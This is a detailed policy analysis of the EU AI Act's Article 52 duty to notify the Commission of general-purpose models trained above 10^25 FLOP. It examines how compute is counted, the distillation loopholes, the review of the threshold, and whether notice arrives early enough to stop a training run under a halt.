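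Designation under Article 52(4) would seldom help a government find out about a run in progress. Several of the criteria need a finished model, since a model still in training has no registered users and few test results. The compute, duration and energy use of a run could be available earlier, but the Commission would first have to know about the run. Designation is therefore mainly a way to catch a model that proves more capable or more widely used than expected from its compute.

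Six months after the decision, Larkspur may ask the Commission to reassess Sparrow. It must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision, for instance that much stronger models have come out and Sparrow is no longer close to the best. The Commission must consider the request but may decline to reassess the model. If it reassesses Sparrow and keeps the designation, Larkspur must wait another six months before asking again. This procedure applies only to models designated under Article 52(4), so it wouldn't cover Wren if the Commission had designated it because Larkspur failed to file.

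### The public list

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of these models, but the Act gives no date for the first version and doesn't specify what the list should include for each model. A list of model names would apparently be enough. The Act's protection for trade secrets matters most for models still in training, since a company may regard the existence of its next model as a secret.

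No official list, designation decision or count of notifications had been found by December 2026, sixteen months after the duty took effect. In late October, the European Commission's page on Article 52 linked to the guidelines but not to a list. In its answers on its new enforcement powers, the Commission did not name the providers that had sent information to the AI Office or say how many there were. The Commission may have published something in a less obvious place, but if so, few people who need the list will have found it.

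The list might be late for ordinary reasons. The deadline for models from before August 2025 has not yet passed, so a list published now could omit some well-known models. Companies may also have disputed their classification or objected that an entry would disclose a trade secret. The Commission has not explained the delay, so it is impossible to tell whether any of these is the cause.

The AI Office seems to have its own idea of which companies belong on the list. The lawyer Mätzler, whose firm represents GPAI providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office's first formal requests, in August 2026, put additional questions to providers of models with systemic risk. The office could hardly have asked them these questions without deciding who they were.

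The Commission didn't publicly identify the companies that received those questions on safety, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, reportedly confirmed that developers of some of the most advanced models were among them. A later cash.ch report named two of the companies in its headline, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* ("Brussels demands information from OpenAI and Anthropic over AI attacks").

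A published list would be useful even if it had only names, because Larkspur's employees, customers and competitors could notice that Wren was missing and tell the AI Office. The Carnegie proposal relied on customers in a similar way. At present, a European hospital that wants to use Wren has no official list to check.

### Who can read the record

Only the Commission receives the notification itself. Its AI Office handles it and can put further questions to Larkspur. Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, national authorities and others who help apply the law to keep what they learn confidential, including trade secrets and source code. The same protection covers information that providers supply under Article 55, such as their evaluations and incident reports, according to the part of the Act reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*.

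The governments of EU member states don't automatically receive a copy. Their supervisory authorities can ask the AI Office to request a provider's technical documentation if they need it for their own tasks. A German authority investigating a recruitment tool that runs on Wren could do this. The route would be less suitable for a ministry that only wanted to know how many large training runs were under way in Europe, because the request has to serve a supervisory task under the Act.

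Governments outside the EU have no right to see the filing. Suppose Larkspur trains Wren in a rented data centre in Texas. Canada has authority over the company and the United States has authority over the building, but neither would learn of the run from Article 52. Article 78 allows, but does not require, the Commission to share confidential information with regulators in other countries where necessary, if it has an arrangement with them that guarantees adequate confidentiality. A halt agreement that relied on EU notifications would therefore need such an arrangement with each government that had to act on them, and the filings would also have to include the location of the chips.

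## How is training compute counted, and is 10^25 still the right line?

Larkspur's duty to notify depends on one estimate, that Wren will need 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The AI Act contains little guidance on making such an estimate. One of its recitals counts the compute used for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. The European Commission gives more detail in an annex to its 2025 guidelines. Because techniques change too quickly for a complete list, the annex starts with a general rule that providers should count all the compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, then sorts common cases by whether they count.

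| Use of compute | Does it count towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including data the developer discards | Yes |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one or uses as its starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and adversarial testing | No |
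| Exploratory experiments that only teach the staff something | No |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

Synthetic data is material that an AI model generates for use in training. If an older Larkspur model writes 100 practice problems for Wren and the engineers keep the best 10, Larkspur must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10. The compute used to generate public synthetic data doesn't count, because a developer may be unable to tell that data apart from other web data. A company could therefore generate a large dataset, publish it, and leave the compute out of its total, but few companies would give competitors the data just to avoid a filing.

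In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens the behaviour that earns good scores. A second model, the reward model, often gives the scores. Larkspur can ignore the compute used to train the reward model but must count the compute used to adjust Wren's own parameters. The annex doesn't mention the compute Wren uses to make its attempts. That compute would presumably count under the general rule, since the attempts serve much the same purpose as private synthetic data, but a company could argue otherwise.

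The exclusion of experiments may be the largest in practice. Larkspur could spend 5 × 10^25 FLOP on hundreds of small trial runs to find a better way to train Wren, and none of that compute would count. This is reasonable for measuring one model's capabilities. But a halt that counted compute this way would leave out a lot, because such experiments produce many of the improvements that let the next model do more with less compute.

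Heim and Koessler (2024) proposed counting only pre-training compute. They reasoned that scaling laws describe pre-training, that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the compute (14% in the largest case they knew of), and that it would be impractical to re-measure a model every time another company fine-tuned it. Developers have since come to rely more on the later stages of training. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), which Heim co-wrote for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, recommends counting all computation that directly changes a model's parameters unless there is a clear reason to leave it out. The Act's broad approach now looks like the better choice.

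### Two ways to estimate the total

The hardware-based method uses this formula:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H their peak speed in FLOP per second, and U their utilisation, the average share of peak speed they reach. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data, so U is well below 100%. In its examples, the European Commission assumes a utilisation of 50% and, for an H100 chip, a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second.

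Suppose Larkspur trains Wren on 10,000 H100s for 54 days, or about 4.7 million seconds. The formula gives 10,000 chips × 4.7 million seconds × 989 trillion FLOP per second × 0.5 utilization, or about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. At full speed, the same chips would do that much computation in about four weeks.

Before a run starts, utilisation is partly a guess, and the guess can decide whether a company has to file. An engineer could defend an estimate of either 45% or 50%. If Larkspur planned a 25-day run on the same chips, it would expect 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP at 45% utilisation, which is below the 10^25 threshold, and 1.07 × 10^25 at 50%, which is above it.

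The architecture-based method needs only a simple approximation for many language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. The forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, takes roughly two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many, or four.

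If Wren has 250 billion parameters and Larkspur pre-trains it on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 2.25 × 10^25 FLOP, and fine-tuning brings the total to 2.3 × 10^25. One of the Commission's own examples has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has 600 million parameters but took more compute, 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

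The approximation holds for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only some of the parameters for each token. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 100 billion for each token, putting the full trillion into the formula would overstate its compute about tenfold. The developer would have to count the operations the model performs.

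### The 30% margin

A provider may estimate training compute by any method, as long as it believes the estimate is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. It must document its assumptions and how uncertain they are. The Commission allows this margin because providers often must estimate compute before training is complete.

Say Larkspur plans another model, Heron, and properly estimates its training compute at 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The true figure could be anywhere from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25. At the top of that range, Heron would be over the threshold, but Larkspur wouldn't have filed. Larkspur must keep tracking its compute, but if its final count has the same error as its first, nobody at the company will notice. Any model with an estimate above about 7.7 × 10^24 could really be over the threshold.

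The 30% margin of error doesn't matter much for spotting frontier models. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute used in the largest runs grows about fourfold a year, and at that rate 30% is about ten weeks of growth. The margin would matter more if a treaty banned runs above 10^25 FLOP, because a company could break the ban by accident. Inspectors would then need either a tighter rule on estimates or a limit low enough to allow for the error.

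### The distillation gap

Distillation means training a small model to imitate a larger model's answers. The small model can become far more capable than one trained on ordinary text with the same compute. The compute used to train the larger model doesn't count towards the small model's total.

A hypothetical parent model has 2 trillion parameters and took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, fifty times the EU threshold. Its developer wants a cheaper model with 100 billion parameters.

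1. It pre-trains the small model on 10 trillion tokens of public text, which takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP.
2. The parent writes 500 billion tokens of worked answers. These are private, so the compute for writing them counts. At two operations per parameter per token, that is 2 × 10^24 FLOP.
3. The developer trains the small model on the answers, which adds 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

The total is 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold and a sixtieth of what the parent needed.

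The rule on private synthetic data partly limits this. If the parent generated 5 trillion tokens of such data, generating them alone would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP and put the small model over the threshold. A developer can also make a small model by cutting down the parent and continuing to train what is left. The compute used to train the parent's parameters then counts towards the small model's total, which would be more than 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Two small models with similar abilities could therefore have totals that differ by a factor of sixty.

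The Commission accepts that distillation makes it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins, so it might treat a company's distilled model as another stage in the parent model's lifecycle. That is less likely if the small model had its own large pre-training run, as it does here, and it wouldn't apply to a different company that collected the parent's answers through a public API.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) discusses distillation as one form of model reuse. The other loopholes it covers are fine-tuning, model expansion (growing a larger model from a smaller one) and inference, the compute a model uses when it answers. The annex handles fine-tuning and expansion fairly well when one company does all the work, since it counts both fine-tuning and any parameters the developer starts from. It leaves out inference, except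 when the answers become private training data.

Distillation would be a particular problem for a halt, because powerful models would still exist after it began. Developers could use them to train new, smaller models with some of the same abilities, without any run that reaches 10^25.

### Compute as a measure of capability

Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that a compute threshold is hard to evade, since a developer who cuts compute ends up with a weaker model. Distillation weakens that claim. Their stronger argument is that tests of a model's abilities or a count of its users would be more informative about its risks but come too late for a first filter, and that regulators can add them afterwards.

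Sara Hooker, who led a research lab at the AI company Cohere at the time, took the opposite view in her 2024 essay *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. She expected current thresholds to fail to reduce risk. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a briefing for policymakers, draws on the essay and also criticises FLOP as a unit. Cohere builds language models, so it has an interest in how they are regulated.

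Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misjudged the purpose of thresholds, because a filter that only decides which models deserve a closer look can be crude. This answers her objection to false alarms quite well, since a harmless model over the threshold means only some paperwork and testing for its developer. It deals less well with dangerous models below the threshold, which never get the closer look unless the Commission designates them.

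Dangerous models below the threshold have become more plausible since 2024. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. MIRI's team cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. If that is right, a developer could match GPT-4 three years later with about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU threshold.

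Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have further weakened the link between training compute and capability. Much of their ability comes from inference, so the same trained model can do better by working for longer. Epoch AI declined to estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3 from their test scores for this reason. It thinks the smaller versions, such as o3-mini and o4-mini, were probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, although they are much better than GPT-4 at mathematics and programming.

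Erben and colleagues accept that pre-training compute is now less closely linked to capabilities, and cite reasoning at inference time, synthetic data and self-play, in which a model improves by practising against itself. They also admit that outsiders know little about how reasoning models are trained. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, was the only maker of such models that had published details of its training methods, so the team relied partly on informal conversations with employees. They still consider compute the best proxy available before a model's release.

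Epoch AI tested whether it could estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, using models whose compute it knew. Its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is fairly close given that the models' compute varied more than fiftyfold. But the test left out reasoning models, and a twofold error can put a model on the wrong side of the 10^25 threshold. Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25.

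CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, objects to the threshold on legal grounds. The Act was originally meant to be technologically neutral and to regulate AI by its use, and CERRE regards a one-dimensional threshold as a significant departure from that approach. The same objection would apply to almost any registry of training runs, since a government has to decide which runs to register before it knows how anyone will use the models.

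Hooker's criticism has held up as a warning against a fixed threshold, but it is a weaker argument against using compute as a first filter, provided someone keeps adjusting the threshold.

### How many models are above 10^25?

Epoch AI lists 33 publicly known models at or above 10^25 FLOP. It believes another 22 are below that threshold but can't rule them out, so the maximum is 55. The newest entries date from about mid-2025, so the list lacks every model released since then.

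Two reports from spring 2026 both cite Epoch AI but give very different counts of models above the threshold. In April, the website Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) counted 12. A month later, its *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) gave more than 30 and described the number as having more than doubled. Developers almost certainly didn't train that many frontier models in a month. The two reports probably counted different collections, since the April figure came from Epoch AI's database of "notable" models, and Epoch AI keeps several overlapping collections with different entry criteria. The later figure of 33 is more reliable because it is backed by named models.

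Even that figure is uncertain. Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision and ten as speculative. Six models fall between 1.0 and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so their developers' own estimates could have been below the threshold and still within the 30% margin. The list also includes models that may never have reached the EU market, so it isn't a count of the notifications the Commission should have received.

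The number of models above the threshold will keep rising as long as the threshold stays at 10^25. Epoch AI concluded in a separate projection that regulators using any training-compute threshold must either handle a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

### The review of the threshold

By July 2025, France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Experts including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a way to rebut the classification. The Act already lets a provider argue that its model is an exception, so they presumably wanted something stronger or easier to use. The Commission planned to brief member states that September and preferred to keep the question separate from its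 wider simplification of digital rules.

In October 2025, the Joint Research Centre published six studies by outside experts on topics such as how to identify high-impact capabilities and whether a model's reach should count. The one by Erben and colleagues recommended that the threshold capture the 10 to 20 most advanced models, with regular reviews to keep it at that level. The studies give the experts' own views and do not bind the Commission.

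The review then slowed down. The Commission listed it among its priorities for 2026 in an internal note early that year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In the same note, the Commission moved work on the criteria for systemic risk down the list, putting off a step that might have made it less dependent on compute. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although experts and EU governments wanted one and tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months.

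The threshold was still 10^25 in December 2026, with no sign of a delegated act to change it. The AI Board, where member states coordinate on the Act, discussed recent technological developments on 18 November. Uuk (2026) describes the meeting in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* and mentions no decision on the threshold. Because of the three-month period for objections, even a delegated act adopted in December could hardly take effect before March 2027.

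### What a higher threshold would do to the record

Heim and Koessler give better algorithms as a reason to lower a threshold and cheaper computing as a reason to raise it, because cheaper computing brings smaller companies into scope and leaves regulators with more models to supervise. The Act's focus on the most advanced models favours raising the threshold as the frontier moves. A halt plan favours lowering it, because the concern there is how dangerous a model could be, whatever its rank.

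Epoch AI's list gives a rough idea of what an increase would remove. It has numerical estimates for 25 of the 33 models.

| Threshold | Models at or above it | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 25 | 12 |
| 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 12 | 6 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 2 |

A threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would exclude both models from France's Mistral, which are estimated at 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25. This may help to explain the French position. Only American companies and China's Zhipu would remain. At 10^26, the list would shrink to one model each from xAI and Anthropic. The eight models without numerical estimates include several from OpenAI and Google, and some of those may also be above 10^26. A list from late 2026 would have more models at the top, but a higher threshold would still remove smaller developers first.

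A higher threshold would suit a safety regulator with limited staff, but it would seriously weaken the monitoring of a halt, because once the leading companies had stopped, governments would need to watch the next ones down. A company that trains a model with 10^25 FLOP this year and increases its compute fourfold annually will reach 10^26 in about 20 months. The Commission should hear about that company at the start of this period under the present threshold, but only at the end under a threshold of 10^26. The recommendation to catch only the top 10 to 20 models has the same drawback.

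The case for raising the threshold rests mostly on the other duties that come with systemic risk, which are expensive for a small company, while filing a notification costs very little. But Article 52 ties notification to the same threshold as those duties, so a delegated act that raised the threshold to spare Mistral the evaluations would also remove its models from the Commission's record.

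## Does notification come early enough to stop a training run?

A notification can help a government stop a training run only if it arrives before the run ends, and preferably before the run begins. Under Article 52, the two weeks for filing can start either when the model passes 10^25 FLOP or when the company learns that it will. The Commission could hear about a large run months before it begins if the two weeks start when the company learns this, but could hear about the same run on its last day if they start only when the model passes the threshold.

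### Notice before training

The case for early notice in *Recital 112* is that companies plan training in advance, so a provider can know whether its model will pass the threshold "before the training is completed". Read literally, that phrase would include the day before training ended. The European Commission's guidelines go further and count the two-week notification period from an estimate made before the run starts.

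Law firms' advice to clients on this point varies slightly in strength. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, a company may have to notify before training is complete if it can reasonably foresee passing the threshold. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* is firmer, saying that providers should make the estimate before starting a large run and notify the Commission if it is high enough.

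In the best case, this would give the Commission plenty of warning. Suppose Larkspur reserves 10,000 chips in January for a run that starts in May, and works out Wren's compute the same month. It would have to file by mid-February, at least ten weeks before training. That is close to the early notice nuclear inspectors get under the modified Code 3.1.

But the Commission sets no minimum interval between the estimate and the run. If Larkspur finishes its estimate the evening before training starts and then takes the full two weeks, the notice arrives on day 14 of the run. Article 52 requires notice "without delay", which should discourage this, since two weeks is the outer limit and a one- or two-page filing takes an afternoon to write. The Commission would still have to show afterwards that Larkspur had been slow.

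A company could also dispute when it "knew". Suppose Larkspur plans Wren at 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP but expects a one-in-three chance of abandoning the run if the first week's results are poor. Under the guidelines it should file before training, because it can reasonably foresee that passing the threshold is "reasonably likely". But the Act itself uses the stronger word "known", and Larkspur could argue that it did not know it would pass the threshold until the first results came in.

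The Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as beginning when the large pre-training run begins, and the duty in Article 52 applies "where a general-purpose AI model meets the condition". So a company might also argue that it has nothing to notify before the run, because no model exists yet. That argument would probably fail, because a duty triggered by a condition that "will be met" has to cover future events.

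### Notice after the model passes the threshold

A company that wanted to file as late as possible would rely on the word "or" in Article 52, which gives two starting points for the deadline. Larkspur could claim that it complies if it trains Wren past 10^25 FLOP and files within two weeks of that day. The claim is weak, because it would make the words about a requirement that "will be met" almost redundant. This timetable still matters, because a company that ignored the guidelines or estimated carelessly would end up filing on it.

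The arithmetic needs some assumptions. A company has 100,000 chips of the H100 class, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, and reaches 35% of that peak on average. All the chips work on one run without a break, and the run's target is 10^26 FLOP, ten times the threshold. The cluster then performs:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 = 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP per second

That is about 3 × 10^24 FLOP a day. The model passes 10^25 FLOP after about 3.3 days, and the run finishes after about 33. A company that files two weeks after passing 10^25 FLOP does so on day 17, when just over half of the training is complete. With 200,000 chips, the model passes 10^25 FLOP after 1.7 days and the run finishes after 16.5, so the notice arrives when the training is about 95% complete. Officials would have less than a day to read it, find the data centre and stop the run.

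The table compares this with a company that makes its estimate just before the run and takes the full two weeks to file. Wren's figures assume 50% utilisation, as in the earlier estimate of its compute.

| Run | Length of run | Share complete if the notice comes two weeks after the start | Share complete if the notice comes two weeks after passing 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wren, 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 chips | 54 days | 26% | 69% |
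| 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips | 33 days | 42% | 52% |
| 10^26 FLOP on 200,000 chips | 16.5 days | 85% | 95% |
| 10^27 FLOP on 200,000 chips | 165 days | 8% | 9% |

Which event starts the two-week notification period matters little for the two largest clusters, because they pass 10^25 FLOP within days. Most of their delay comes from the two weeks. For a smaller company like Larkspur, the starting event matters a great deal.

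In a run of 10^27 FLOP, the regulator would still have five months to act, but the company would already have done a lot of training, even if it was a small percentage of the total. If the company files two weeks after crossing the threshold, the model has received 10^25 FLOP plus two weeks of the cluster's work, whatever the planned total. On 200,000 chips that is about 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than four times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 and roughly 95 times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, so a company that obeyed an order to stop that day would still have a recent copy. The copy would usually be weaker than a finished model with the same compute, but the company could fine-tune it and use it.

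Different assumptions can change these results substantially. At 50% utilisation, 200,000 chips would finish the 10^26 run in less than 12 days, so a notice filed two weeks after the start would arrive after training had ended. Breakdowns or splitting the chips between several projects would lengthen the run, and fine-tuning usually adds time at the end. Compute used to generate private synthetic data also counts, so a company that used 10^25 FLOP for this would reach the threshold before pre-training began. In that case, even a filing timed from the crossing could arrive early.

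A company can follow the guidelines in good faith and still not notify the Commission until training is half complete. For example, the company with 100,000 chips might plan a three-day run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP and, correctly, not file. On the third day, the results are so good that it decides to keep going to 10^26. It learns that day that the model will pass the threshold, and has until day 17 to notify, by which time the run has used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

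### Does the duty apply before a model is on the market?

All of this applies only if a company has obligations to the Commission while it is still training a model. The AI Act regulates products, and several of its provisions suggest that companies have none at that stage.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models still in research, development or prototyping. Under Article 2(8), the Act also doesn't cover research, testing or development on AI models before they reach the market or enter service. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from a professional association for privacy specialists, concludes from these two provisions that the Act regulates only models that companies place on the EU market. On that reading, Wren isn't legally a general-purpose AI model while it is in training, and the Act doesn't cover Larkspur's work on it.

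Larkspur could add that it isn't yet Wren's provider, because it hasn't placed Wren on the market. The European Commission describes the rules as applying to providers that place models on the EU market. According to Recital 97, the obligations should apply "once" a model has been placed on the market.

Recital 112 is the clearest sign that lawmakers wanted notice during development, but recitals have limited force. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary, cites EU Court of Justice rulings from 1998 to 2026 for the principle that a recital can't override the articles of a law. He applies it to a different recital, on scientific research, but a company could make the same objection to Recital 112, arguing that if Article 2(8) exempts development, a recital can't undo the exemption.

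The Commission doesn't need Recital 112 to create the duty, because the words "it becomes known that it will be met" are in Article 52 itself. Courts generally try not to read one provision in a way that deprives another of effect, and if the duty began only at release, those words would rarely apply. They could still cover a model already on sale whose developer planned to train it past the threshold, but it is hard to believe that the drafters had only that case in mind. The recital can then help to explain the article, which is the proper use of a recital. Pistillo also cites a 1989 ruling for this point.

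Recital 97 also offers some support for an early duty. In the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", and the exclusion covers models a developer uses before release for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. Larkspur is training Wren in order to sell it, which is arguably a further purpose. A sceptic would reply that development means making a product ready for sale.

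The Commission's explanations favour early notice, though their wording varies. Lexis+, a legal information service, reports that a Commission question-and-answer paper accepts that some duties relate to the development stage, including notification, documenting training and testing, and reducing the sources of systemic risk. In its general answers on the guidelines, the Commission writes that providers must notify it "when developing a model with systemic risk", but further down the same page it describes the duty as concerning models "to be placed on the EU market". The two descriptions are consistent if the company intends to sell its model in the EU, but they don't settle what happens if it hasn't decided.

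Nobody knows how much of a model's development Article 2(8) exempts. Pistillo divides development into experiments and planning, pre-training, and the later work that improves the base model, and concludes that the exemption might cover all three or only some. If it covers only the small experiments, the Commission can require notice of a large pre-training run without conflicting with the exemption. If it covers all three, companies have no duty until they put the model to use.

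Pistillo finds a possible starting point earlier than public release. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service, and Pistillo argues that this can include a system used only by the company's staff. He notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before the public could use it. Under his argument, the duties would have started about six months earlier, but the model would already have been good enough for employees to use. The argument matters more for models that companies never release than for stopping a training run.

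Article 52 probably does require a company that intends to sell in the EU to give notice during training. But the guidelines don't bind companies or courts, so if a company contested the point, the Commission would have to win it before the Court of Justice. The most practical solution is to enforce the duty after launch. If Larkspur trains Wren without notifying the Commission and launches it in the EU in the autumn, it is then undeniably the provider, and the Commission can seek a fine on the ground that it should have filed in the spring. Most companies would rather send a short form than risk a fine.

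The threat of a later fine is a reasonable way for a market regulator to enforce the duty to notify, since it gets most filings in on time. It works poorly for stopping a training run, because the company most likely to contest the duty has a reason to keep its run quiet, and a court ruling two years later would come long after the model was finished.

### Filing is enough

Even a notification that arrives months early doesn't oblige the company to wait. Article 52, in the current text published by the European Commission, contains no waiting period, approval requirement or duty to pause. Larkspur can start training the day it files, without waiting for a reply, and can train while the Commission considers any request for an exemption.

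Notifying the Commission under the AI Act does not itself require a provider to pause or slow training. Under EU merger control, by contrast, large companies that notify the Commission of a merger generally can't complete it until the Commission clears it.

The notification duty includes no waiting period because its drafters wanted the information to prepare for a model's release and expected the training to go ahead. According to *Recital 112*, early notice helps the AI Office anticipate the arrival of systemic-risk models on the market and lets providers start talking to it early. Notice is especially important for models that a company plans to release as open source, because compliance measures may be harder to apply once anyone can download the model. For these purposes, the AI Office only needs to hear about the model some time before its release.

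If a notification alarmed the Commission, it might argue that its power to order a provider to reduce a risk extends to pausing a training run. But Article 52 doesn't connect that power to notification, so officials would have to build a case while training continued. The Commission's more familiar powers, such as restricting a model's sale or withdrawing it, take effect after there is a model to sell.

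### The Code of Practice deadlines

The Code of Practice adds two more substantial documents to the notification for companies that have signed it. The safety framework is the company's general plan for assessing and reducing the systemic risks of its models. The model report covers a particular model and gives its test results and the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets the deadlines.

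| Document | Latest date |
|---|---|
| Company confirms its safety framework | Four weeks after notification, and at least two weeks before market release |
| AI Office gets access to the framework | Five business days after the company confirms it |
| AI Office gets access to the model report | Market release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith and has received an interim report |

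Suppose Larkspur submits its notification for Wren on 15 March and starts the 54-day pre-training run the next day. It must confirm its framework by 12 April, and the AI Office can read it by about 19 April, when the run is more than 60% complete. The run ends on 8 May. If Larkspur launches Wren on 1 September, the model report is due that day, almost four months after the run ended. On a cluster of 200,000 chips, a 10^26 run that began on the day of the notification would finish before the company had confirmed its framework.

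The schedule is tighter for a company's first such model than for later ones. A company that already has a framework has sent it to the AI Office, and must assess it at least every 12 months and keep it up to date. So the AI Office would know the company's general approach before the next training run began, but not necessarily anything about the run.

Some of the required contents are forecasts. In the framework, the company must estimate when it will have a model more dangerous, on its own scale of risk levels, than any it has built so far. In the model report, it must describe in general terms how it plans to develop the model over the next six months and how its more advanced models may differ from the current ones. These forecasts would be useful to a government preparing for a halt, perhaps more useful than the FLOP figure in a notification. But they can be vague, and a company may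 give its estimates as a range of dates or a probability distribution.

Signatories to the Code also promise to continue developing a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable, and to reduce the risks before proceeding if they aren't. They must also run lighter tests during training at points they choose in advance, for instance after a certain amount of compute. These commitments could lead a careful company to pause a run at the right moment, but the company writes the criteria, runs the tests and makes the decision. Its framework must describe "whether and, if so, by what process" outsiders, including governments, influence that decision, so a company may answer that they have no influence.

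### How much warning a government would get

The EU duty doesn't reliably produce notice early enough to stop a training run. Under the Commission's interpretation, it could get months of warning from a company that plans months ahead. But the company controls when it finishes its estimate, may then have two weeks to notify, and can start training without waiting for anyone.

At 35% utilisation, 10,000 chips would need about 11 months to reach 10^26 FLOP, while 200,000 would need 16.5 days. The largest clusters can therefore do most of such a run within the two-week notification deadline. This means the deadline gives the least warning about the companies with the most computing power, which are the ones a halt would most need to reach first.

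The duty works better if governments only want to follow what companies are training and prepare rules for later. With a notice on day 14 or day 17, the Commission still learns about a model well before the public can use it. The notice would also help somewhat in a slowdown, because governments could count a run they didn't catch in time against the company's next one.

In practice, the AI Office may learn of a training run earlier than the law requires. Companies that talk regularly with the Office may well mention their next large run long before they file. The Commission hasn't published the dates of any notifications, so outsiders can't tell whether they usually arrive before, during or after training.

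## Which frontier models and developers does the duty miss?

The duty to notify depends on what a developer does with its model, so two identical training runs can be treated differently. Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the threshold. A government planning a halt would want to know about this run whatever the company planned to do with the model, but under the AI Act those plans determine who must notify the European Commission, if anyone.

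| What happens to the model | Who has to notify? |
|---|---|
| The developer sells access to it in the EU | The developer |
| The developer offers it in the EU as a free download | The developer |
| Only the developer's staff use it, to speed up AI research | Disputed |
| The developer sells it only outside the EU, and no product built on it reaches the EU | Nobody |
| The developer clearly excludes the EU, but a French company builds the model into a product it sells there | The French company |
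| An army has it built and uses it for nothing else | Probably nobody |
| The developer builds and uses it only for scientific research | Nobody |
| The developer trains it on proteins instead of text | Probably nobody |

### What the duty reaches

The duty covers any company that sells in the EU, wherever its offices or chips are. The AI Office sent some of its first formal requests for information, in August 2026, to Chinese companies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) ("The European AI law enters the test of practical enforcement"). Mondaq reports that one set of requests, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies that hadn't taken part in the office's informal compliance talks. Most of those companies probably have no model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but the AI Office evidently found them without their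 help.

The duty also covers open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, even when they are released under an open licence. Uploading a model to a public repository for download in the EU counts as placing it on the market, and the European Commission treats the company that uploads it as the provider, not the website that hosts it.

### Models that stay inside the company

Companies often use a model themselves before they release it, and they may never release it. The Commission's guidelines list the ways of placing a model on the EU market, and nearly all involve selling or releasing it. The exception is purely internal use, which counts if the company's products or services for others depend on it or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. Under Recital 97, the duties "should in any case not apply" to other purely internal use.

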